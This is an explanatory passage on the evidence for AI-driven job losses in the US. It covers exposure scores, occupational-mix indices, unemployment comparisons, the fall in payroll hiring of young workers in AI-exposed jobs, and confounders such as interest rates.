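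Even a clear acceleration in productivity growth wouldn't prove that AI was replacing people. An AI assistant in a call centre can increase output per hour whether the employer cuts staff or answers more calls. Productivity can also rise because firms buy other kinds of better equipment, or because low-output businesses close. Revisions to the jobs figures can also change measured productivity growth. The benchmark revision removed about 403,000 jobs from 2025's growth, or a quarter of one percent of employment. If output is unchanged, that alone would raise the year's productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point.

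Slow productivity growth would not rule out job losses from AI either. Firms that cut jobs in anticipation of AI, or to pay for it, may leave work undone and produce less. If an insurer cut its claims staff by 10% and settled 10% fewer claims, its output per hour would not change.

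## Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations across the whole workforce

National totals can hide losses in particular occupations, because job growth in hospitals can offset cuts in call centres. Researchers therefore rank occupations by AI exposure and check whether the most exposed have done worse than the rest since ChatGPT appeared. The broadest comparisons show little difference, which is evidence against a general wave of job losses. But programmers and a few other highly exposed groups have done worse, and these tests could miss an effect on several hundred thousand people.

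### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. For one of the most widely used scores, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks. A task gets 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time it takes. It gets 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

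Before ChatGPT existed, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored abilities instead of tasks. They surveyed about 2,000 online gig workers on how closely various uses of AI related to each ability, then weighted the abilities by their importance in each occupation. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) lists genetic counsellors and financial examiners among the most exposed occupations on this score, and dancers and construction helpers among the least.

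Both scores estimate what AI could do. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined such estimates with records of what people actually do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They count a task only if a language model could speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. A task gets full weight if Claude automates it and half weight if Claude assists a person. Tasks that take up more of the working day count for more.

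Suppose an insurance clerk spends equal time on four tasks: summarising claims, writing letters, checking policies in a company database and inspecting damaged cars. Under Eloundou's method, the first two might score 1, the database work 0.5 and the inspections 0, for an average of 62.5%. If people use Claude to automate the summaries and help with the letters, but not for the other two tasks, Anthropic's method gives (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 37.5%.

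Real gaps can be much wider. Computing and mathematical occupations score 94% on Eloundou's method and 33% on Anthropic's.

The choice of score also changes how occupations rank. Customer service representatives rank second out of roughly 800 occupations on Anthropic's score. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026), divides occupations into four bands by Eloundou's score. Customer service falls outside the top band, below billing clerks and data entry keyers. A study that compares the top band with everyone else would therefore count customer service representatives as less exposed, even though some of the best evidence of displacement comes from customer service at Salesforce and Klarna.

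Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, compared Eloundou's score with an earlier Anthropic measure. Each put about a fifth of American jobs in its most exposed group, but only about half of those jobs were in both groups. They also note that Eloundou's ratings predate the public release of GPT-4 and all later coding tools, so the ratings may miss work that AI can now do.

Exposure scores produced by AI also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading AI models rated the same tasks using Eloundou's method, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The share of occupations rated highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51% across the models, according to IZA World of Labor. Different averages wouldn't affect a study that only ranks occupations if the order stayed the same, but the choice of model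 also changed the results of county-level comparisons, from a clear fall in employment to a small and uncertain rise. A result that appears with only one set of scores is therefore weak evidence.

### Whether the mix of occupations is changing faster

The Yale Budget Lab's best-known test avoids exposure scores altogether. If AI were displacing people on a large scale, some occupations should be shrinking as a share of employment while others grow, so the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The lab measures the change with a dissimilarity index:

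D = ½ × Σ |share of employment now − share at the start|

The Σ means adding up the changes for every occupation, ignoring plus and minus signs. Halving the total avoids counting each move twice, once where the worker left and once where the worker arrived. Here is an economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 40% | 36% | 4 points |
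| Nurses | 35% | 38% | 3 points |
| Builders | 25% | 26% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 8 percentage points, and the index is half that, or 4%. This means 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the lab's researchers compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the faster change had begun before it. A later Brookings review, which dates the commercial computer era from 1984 and the internet era from 1996, also reports no acceleration since ChatGPT's release. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear sign that AI had changed the mix, and no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists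 Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence that no sudden upheaval has taken place, but weaker evidence against a slow one. A technology can wipe out an occupation over a few decades without the overall mix of occupations ever changing unusually fast, as computers did with most typing-pool jobs.

The index also barely responds to fairly large job losses. About 164 million Americans had jobs in November 2026. If 500,000 of them had moved from exposed occupations to others, the index would have risen by only about 0.3 points. If employers replaced junior accountants with senior ones, the index wouldn't change at all. The lab's researchers write that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a burning house.

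### Unemployment among exposed workers

Eckhardt and Goldschlag sorted workers into five equal groups by Felten's score. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.94 points in the least exposed. They also found no increase in exposed workers leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations.

SIEPR extended this comparison into 2026. By then, unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. Because the increases were similar, SIEPR reads them as a sign of a general softening in the job market.

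But the change between the two studies is less comforting. After early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by almost another half a percentage point in the most exposed group and fell slightly in the least exposed group. Some of this could be noise or seasonal, since work such as construction is scarcer in winter. It could also mean that exposed workers have begun to lose an advantage. Ahn and Carollo point out that unemployment in low-exposure jobs normally reacts more to the state of the economy. In an ordinary slowdown, then, the most exposed workers should have fared clearly better, as they had up to early 2025.

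Using their own exposure score, Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude's records. They used difference-in-differences to measure how much the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release. Unemployment had risen slightly in the exposed group relative to the other, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear effect when they varied the cutoff for the exposed group from the top half to the top 5%, or when they used benefit claims instead of survey answers. Anthropic has a stake in the question, but its result is close to those of researchers who don't work for an AI company.

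The main evidence that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations comes from Ahn and Carollo. In their top band, where AI could speed up at least three quarters of an occupation's tasks, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points after late 2022, compared with 0.6 points in the next band and 0.4 in the lower ones. The increase came mostly from unemployed people taking longer to find work, not from more people losing jobs.

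| Comparison | Most exposed group | Rise in its unemployment rate | Rise among the less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2022 to early 2025 | Top fifth, Felten's score | 0.30 points | 0.94 points |
| SIEPR, 2022 to 2026 | Top fifth, Felten's score | 0.77 points | 0.85 points |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, since late 2022 | Top quarter, Anthropic's score | Slightly more than the unexposed, but not clearly | — |
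| Ahn and Carollo, late 2022 to May 2026 | Top 4% of the labour force, Eloundou's score | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the top group. Ahn and Carollo's top band contains only 4% of the labour force, and the next one 19%. Putting the two together gives a group about as large as SIEPR's top fifth:

(4 × 1.4 + 19 × 0.6) ÷ 23 ≈ 0.74 points

That is almost the same as SIEPR's 0.77, though the scores differ and the match may be partly luck. A sharp rise among a few very exposed workers largely disappears once the group includes accountants, receptionists and sales representatives.

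The figures for less exposed workers remain further apart. These figures are uncertain partly because some unemployed people have no recorded occupation, in most cases because they have never worked. When Ahn and Carollo estimated exposure scores for these people, the measured rise in unemployment in the least exposed band went from 0.4 to 0.9 points. The most exposed band still had the larger rise, but the gap between the two bands was half as large.

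Eckhardt and Goldschlag's checks also suggest that the choice of score matters. They repeated their analysis with five scores, and on two of them unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the most exposed than among everyone else. Both of those scores, one of which was Eloundou's, used AI models as raters. The St. Louis Fed found a correlation of 0.57 between AI exposure and rising unemployment from 2022 to 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is fairly strong, since a perfect correlation is 1, but it doesn't show how much unemployment rose. The correlation would be the same if every increase had been ten times smaller.

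Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the underlying unemployment rate (the rate with the economy's ups and downs removed) by about 0.2 points. In a labour force of 170.5 million, that is about 340,000 people. That would matter, but it is far smaller than the general wave of job losses that Amodei forecast. They also saw signs that hiring of highly exposed workers was recovering in the first half of 2026.

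### Programmers, designers and customer service

Programming is the obvious place to look for signs that AI is displacing workers of all ages. Crane and Soto, who also work at the Federal Reserve, defined coders as people in occupations where O*NET rates programming as an important skill, plus software developers. These coders make up about 3.7% of American employment. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by only about 1% a year since.

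A slump in technology companies could have slowed the growth in coder employment even without AI, so Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them. Suppose banks employ 1,000 people, 100 of them coders, and their workforce grows by 5%. If the proportion stayed the same, they would have 105 coders. If they have only 102, the shortfall of three is due to something specific to coding rather than to a change in the size of the banking workforce. After this adjustment, coder employment was still growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

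A slowdown of three percentage points a year among nearly 6 million coders amounts to about 175,000 jobs a year. That is more than the 132,000 a year that Goldman Sachs' estimate implies for AI's net effect on all the industries it affects. Both figures could be right if AI creates enough jobs elsewhere, but it seems more likely that AI explains only part of the slowdown among coders. An occupation that grows by 4.9% a year doubles in under 15 years, so growth was likely to slow at some point. The adjustment also doesn't remove the effect of over-hiring if companies had hired too many programmers in particular.

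Coder employment has also kept growing. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper programming can increase the demand for programmers. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 25% more software. If lower prices lead customers to buy 40% more software, employers need 12% more developers (1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). If customers buy only 10% more, employers need 12% fewer. Crane and Soto expect the larger increase in demand to take time, because companies first have to invent products that use the cheaper code.

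Job postings give some support to the optimistic case. SIEPR, citing Indeed Hiring Lab, reports that postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, which would be surprising if AI were steadily making developers unnecessary. However, postings can grow quickly from a low starting point and still be few, and those for experienced developers don't help beginners.

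The evidence on other fields is thinner. Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, and the company cases make this effect most believable in customer service. If all of Goldman's 132,000 lost jobs a year came from fields with 6 million workers in total, those fields would lose 2.2% of their jobs each year. A loss that size would matter a great deal to designers and call-centre agents, but it would hardly affect a comparison of the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

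Benefit claims also suggest trouble in a few narrow groups. Equitable Growth, a research organisation, describes data in which claims rose for highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in technology or worked in San Francisco. The data's creators warn that other economic influences could have produced the same pattern. A downturn in the technology industry, for example, would affect all three groups.

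### The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A much larger estimate came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued.

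Of the roughly 1.5 million missing jobs, about 700,000 come from the fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend implied but employers never created, so the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend assumed. The table recalculates the shortfall under other assumptions, using a total of roughly 158 million payroll jobs.

| Assumption about white-collar jobs | Expected number now | Shortfall |
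|---|---|---|
| They follow the 2005–19 trend | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| They grow half a point a year more slowly than that from the end of 2019 | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
| They stay at their April 2023 level | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| They grow as fast as all other jobs from April 2023 | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

The trend may be too steep or too shallow. An ageing population and lower immigration would have slowed job growth in the 2020s even without AI. If they would have slowed annual white-collar growth by about two thirds of a percentage point, there is no shortfall. But the 2005–19 period includes the 2008 recession, and a trend that began after it would probably be steeper and give a larger shortfall. Starting in April 2023 is also a problem, because companies had just been through a hiring boom.

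The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so white-collar employment has clearly done worse than other employment. This is stronger evidence of a problem specific to office jobs than any of the unemployment comparisons. But it doesn't show that AI is the cause, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

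They also say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This fits the low layoffs of 2026, but a shortfall in employment doesn't prove it, because layoffs would produce the same shortfall.

### How large an effect must be to show

Most of the unemployment comparisons use the household survey, which is too small to give reliable figures for individual occupations. Suppose it reaches 60,000 people in the labour force in a month, and 1% of them, or 600, belong to a particular occupation. At 4% unemployment, 24 would be out of work, and chance could easily move that number by eight in either direction. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% would add only six people, too few to distinguish from chance.

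Combining occupations and months makes the estimates more precise, but the gain is limited. People stay in the survey for four months in a row and return a year later, so a year of data contains far fewer than twelve separate samples. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their comparison could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to the unexposed group's.

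If the exposed group makes up a quarter of the labour force, it contains about 43 million people. A one-point rise in its unemployment rate would then mean about 430,000 more unemployed people, equal to more than three years of job losses at the pace Goldman estimates. If half of the people who lose work to AI have found other jobs or stopped looking by the time they are surveyed, AI could displace about 850,000 people before the effect became clear. A white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 6% would be easy to detect.

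A larger survey wouldn't solve every problem, because less exposed workers may also lose their jobs because of AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker, who is exposed to AI, and two less skilled workers, who are less exposed. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives that person some of the others' work and dismisses one of them. Something similar happens if a programmer who can't find work takes a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In both cases AI has reduced employment, but comparing the two groups makes exposed workers look safer.

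Averages over all ages can also hide job losses among people starting their careers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% among people aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026. If that age group made up 8% of workers in those occupations, the fall would reduce total employment there by less than 1%. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on overall unemployment had been slight.

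## Measuring the fall in hiring of young workers

The household survey is too small to track young workers in particular occupations. In a typical month it reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the three Stanford economists who warned of the fall in August 2025. The payroll data they used cover between 250,000 and 350,000 people of that age, and are the main evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs that AI could do. Most other data also show a fall, but estimates of its size vary widely.

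### The payroll records

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that headcounts don't change just because ADP wins or loses a client. They include only full-time employees under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month.

They divide these workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, mainly using Eloundou's score. Cleaners and home health aides are in the least exposed fifth, registered nurses and truck drivers in the middle, and software developers in the most exposed.

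About 30% of the workers have no recorded job title. Where possible, the researchers fill in the missing titles from the same person's earlier or later records. By June 2026, employment of the youngest group in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 12% with these titles filled in and 8% without them.

The sample also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations, and includes very few firms with under 10 employees. Total employment in the sample grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate, perhaps because it includes only firms that survived. ADP supports the Stanford lab financially, but it can review the paper only to protect confidential information.

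### The six findings

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report six facts:

1. There is no sign of job losses across the whole workforce. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4% after November 2022, compared with about 6% in the whole sample.
2. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen far behind that of people their age in other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
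3. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study.
4. It comes from fewer hires, not from more departures.
5. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.
6. Employers have changed how many people they employ, but not base pay.

Among young people starting new jobs, base pay shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure. If hiring had fallen because too few young people applied, employers would probably have had to offer more, so this is weak evidence that the change came from employers. The pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of earnings in some exposed jobs.

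### How the 19% is calculated

The headline figure compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. Equal growth would have given 110:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

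That leaves a shortfall of 19%, although the number of young people in these jobs actually fell by only 11%.

The calculation assumes that, without AI, young workers' employment in exposed jobs would have changed at the same rate as in less exposed jobs. That assumption fails if young people who can't get exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. Suppose there are 100 young workers, 57 of them in exposed jobs, the same share as in the sample in 2022. Five who would have become programmers become nursing assistants instead. Exposed employment falls from 57 to 52, or 9%, and other employment rises from 43 to 48, or 12%. The same formula gives a shortfall of 18%, although all 100 still have jobs.

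The real figures don't look much like this example. Total employment in the age group fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%, within the 5% to 16% range for other ages, so they don't seem to have moved into those jobs in unusual numbers. Still, some of the 19% may reflect people working in different jobs rather than out of work.

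### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

The first version of the study reported a 13% decline, using data to July 2025. A November 2025 version reported 16%, using data to September. Both figures came from a different calculation than the 19% figure, so the three do not form a single series.

That calculation removed changes that affected a whole firm. If a software company cut its exposed and less exposed staff by 20% each, the cut wouldn't count, because the mix of staff stayed the same. The 2026 version instead leads with the simple comparison, which requires fewer assumptions. By that measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Comparing the 13% from the earlier calculation with the 19% would overstate the increase by two percentage points.

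The older method has also become less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. When they applied the firm-selection rules from the August 2025 version to the new data, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth was less than half its original size and could have been due to chance. The decline in the next fifth persisted, at about 12%. The simple comparison is more stable, but it includes the effects of anything that happened to firms employing many young people in exposed jobs, whether or not AI was involved.

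### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count hires and separations by comparing each firm's payroll with the previous month's. They calculate annual rates by dividing twelve months of hires or separations by the number of workers a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. If firms were dismissing young programmers to replace them with AI, separations in exposed jobs should have fallen less, or risen. But a gap in hiring between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022.

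Slower hiring shrinks this age group quickly because people leave it by turning 26. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages. Each year 25 of them turn 26, so even if no one leaves the firm, it must hire 25 more to keep the number steady. If it hires only 20, it will have 95 young analysts a year later.

A general hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could reduce the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI faster than in other jobs, even if employers cut all hiring equally. This is because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs started at 18. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree. They also found one among people aged 18 to 21, though the figures for that group are more erratic. So a general slowdown probably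 isn't the whole explanation.

Atkinson and Yamco reached a similar result with different data. They found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into work from outside the labour force, rather than because of layoffs or a lower chance of finding work among the unemployed. A student who accepts a job before graduating makes this kind of move, and if the job offer never comes, layoff statistics don't record the loss.

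### Automating and complementary uses of AI

If AI is responsible, young workers should fare worst in jobs where AI does the work itself. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which are sorted into automation and complementary use. Telling Claude to write a report counts as automation, while writing the report and asking Claude to check it counts as complementary use.

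Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the highest share of automation, but in those with the highest share of complementary use, it grew about as fast as in any other occupations. When the two relationships were estimated together, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower where automation was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is the typical distance of an occupation from the average. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. A higher share of complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

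This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general downturn wouldn't obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude. But the people who use Claude for an occupation's tasks may not work in that occupation. A shop owner who asks Claude to write a web page adds to the automation score of web developers. That is right in a sense, since the owner might otherwise have hired a developer, but it doesn't show how developers' own employers use AI. Claude also classifies the uses, and it may misjudge what a user intends to do with an answer.

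Location provides a little more evidence. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and least in the states where they use it least. It also fell by 21% in the West but only 7% in the South. However, a slump in the technology industry could produce much the same geographic pattern.

### The shortfall as a share of all jobs

The 19% applies to a small part of the workforce. About 57% of the young workers in the sample had exposed jobs in November 2022, and young workers were less than 10% of the sample. The shortfall is 21 jobs for every 100 exposed jobs at the start, so as a share of all the jobs it is at most:

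0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10 ≈ 0.012

That is 1.2%, or about 1% if the young make up 8% of workers. In a sample of 4 million people, 1% would be roughly 40,000 jobs.

A shortfall this small hardly shows in the figures for all workers. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly update of the Stanford figures, that employment across all ages in July 2026 was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in all occupations was down 1.3%.

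### Tucker's evidence from government records

The most useful check on the ADP data comes from the Census Bureau. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used administrative records that link workers to their employers, so the results don't depend on which firms buy payroll services from ADP. Because these records don't give occupations, Tucker compared industries within each state, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed they were to AI.

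In the most exposed fifth of these groups, statistically adjusted employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. A drop in hiring caused most of the decline, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

This is fairly close to the Stanford result. Tucker's ten quarters end in mid-2025, when the Stanford shortfall was about 15%. Comparing industries should also make the gap look smaller, because exposed industries employ some people in less exposed jobs.

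In Tucker's results, the hiring rate of young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025. This doesn't mean that the lost jobs had come back, because the rate is hires divided by employment, and both can fall together. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If it shrinks to 88 young employees and hires 35 a year, the rate is still about 40%, but five fewer young people get jobs each year.

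The timing of the fall is harder to explain by AI use. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but even by autumn 2025 only about 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Few employers could have handed young people's work to AI in early 2023. Some may have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, but such a fast fall also makes other causes more likely.

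### The smaller gap in the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey of households, gives a much smaller figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations between 2022 and 2024. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the ADP sample and 2.2 points lower in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error ran from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

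Limiting the survey to full-time employees, like those in the ADP data, hardly changed the gap. The industry figures explain more:

| Industry | Gap in ADP | Gap in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Goods production | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
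| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial firms, which employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and 22% of those in the national survey. Their results differ most for schools, hospitals and government, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in AI-exposed jobs than in others.

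Part of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey responses. The bureau weights each response by the number of people it represents, and it revised those weights substantially for 2024, mainly because it had improved its estimates of immigration. If every respondent counts equally, the overall gap widens from 2.2 points to 4.7, and the lead of the exposed jobs in education, health and public administration shrinks from 24.5 points to 11.2.

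Young people may therefore be finding office jobs at hospitals, schools and public bodies that ADP's sample mostly misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the similar possibility that jobs are moving to employers outside their sample. If so, their figures are accurate for the firms they cover but overstate the problem nationally.

### Why graduate unemployment has hardly moved

Unemployment among recent graduates was unusually high when alarm about AI and jobs began in 2025, but it was about the same a year later. If young people were losing access to jobs exposed to AI, one might expect it to have risen.

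Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered a labour market where AI was much more widely used. They compared June to August with the same months of earlier years, because graduates' unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no jump. Recent graduates' unemployment also hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

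The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. The result rules out a dramatic deterioration, but it comes from the household survey, whose small sample could hide a modest one.

*Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a related argument. Young graduates' jobs are much more exposed to AI than those of young people without degrees, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over two to three years. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of the weak youth job market. The report's other main finding, that 85% of young graduates work in growing occupations, is much less reassuring because the report divides all jobs into only seven broad groups,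 so nurses and programmers both count as professionals. The 85% also includes the one in eight young graduates who work in service jobs, many of which don't require a degree.

Unemployment can stay flat while hiring into AI-exposed jobs falls, because graduates who don't get those jobs usually take other work or return to university. Suppose that out of 100 graduates, 60 used to get exposed jobs, 34 got other jobs and six were unemployed. Now 50 get exposed jobs, 43 get other jobs, one goes back to university and six are unemployed. Exposed employment has fallen by a sixth, but the unemployment rate has risen only from 6.0% to 6.1%.

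*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides some evidence that graduates are moving into lower-paying sectors. It compares graduates by how exposed their degree subjects are to AI. Among the most exposed, the share in work soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because of these moves. This is compatible with the flat pay in the ADP data, since a graduate who works in a café instead of as an analyst earns less even if pay in both jobs stays the same.

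### Evidence from France and Canada

Other countries had different interest rates and hiring booms, so they provide a partial check on whether the pattern is peculiar to the United States. In October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. The paper found that since late 2022 employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

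French newspapers and websites reported larger-sounding numbers from the study. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% drop in junior hiring in office occupations. Both figures measure hiring, so they don't mean that 75,000 jobs disappear each year, especially as fewer people were leaving permanent jobs. A firm that offered a young person a temporary contract instead of a permanent one would also add to the fall in permanent contracts.

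The French result is nevertheless similar to the American one, with less hiring of young people in exposed jobs, fewer departures and little change in total employment. In June 2026, DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's economics department, saw signs of slower employment growth among young workers but concluded that existing studies couldn't determine AI's total effect on jobs.

Canadian data provide weaker support for a link between AI and the fall in hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. That doesn't rule out a smaller effect in exposed jobs, but it suggests that most of the Canadian decline had another cause.

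### How large the national shortfall could be

Because American sources disagree, estimates of the national total vary widely. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that 8% of the 164 million Americans with jobs, or about 13 million people, are aged 22 to 25. Perhaps 10 million of them are under 25.

| Assumption | Jobs missing for young people |
|---|---|
| The whole country matches the ADP sample | About 1.6 million |
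| The ADP gap is too large by as much as the unweighted national survey suggests | About 560,000 |
| The ADP gap is too large by as much as the weighted national survey suggests | About 260,000 |
| Tucker's 12% fall affects a fifth of workers aged 22 to 24 | About 240,000 by mid-2025 |

The first estimate is almost certainly too high, because the ADP sample overrepresents exposed occupations and young people in the industries with the widest gap. The estimate from Tucker's study may be too low, because it covers only the most exposed fifth and stops in mid-2025. The survey-based estimates depend on the assumption that the two sources have differed by the same proportion since 2024, which nobody can yet check. The weighted survey is also consistent with a gap of zero.

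A shortfall of a few hundred thousand jobs therefore seems more likely than one of more than a million. A shortfall of 300,000 would be about 2% of employment in this age group and 0.2% of all employment. Some of the young people affected will have found other work, and AI may have caused only part of the shortfall. The uncertainty is much smaller for professional, information and financial firms, where both ADP and the national survey show a gap of more than 20 percentage points by 2024.

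## Separating AI from interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Young people's employment has clearly fallen behind in the office jobs that AI could do, at least in professional, information and financial firms. It is much harder to show that AI is the reason, because several other changes affected the same jobs at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies were already cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. These causes, together with remote work, probably explain much of the decline up to 2023. An AI effect from about 2024 remains possible, but nobody has yet measured it separately.

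### The overlapping events of 2022

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Offices close, remote work spreads and technology companies hire heavily |
| January 2022 | A US tax change makes it more expensive to develop software |
| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job postings peak in the occupations most exposed to AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
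| March 2023 | OpenAI lets other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software |
| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT for large businesses |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software |

A comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs before and after November 2022 could therefore credit ChatGPT with the effects of earlier events.

Researchers can check whether the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They can also leave out the occupations that another possible cause hit hardest, or compare occupations that this other cause should have affected equally. These methods work poorly when two causes affect nearly the same jobs.

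### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of future profits. A software project that will earn $100 in ten years is worth about $91 today at an interest rate of 1%, but only $61 at 5%. Companies that depend on such projects have good reason to stop hiring when rates rise.

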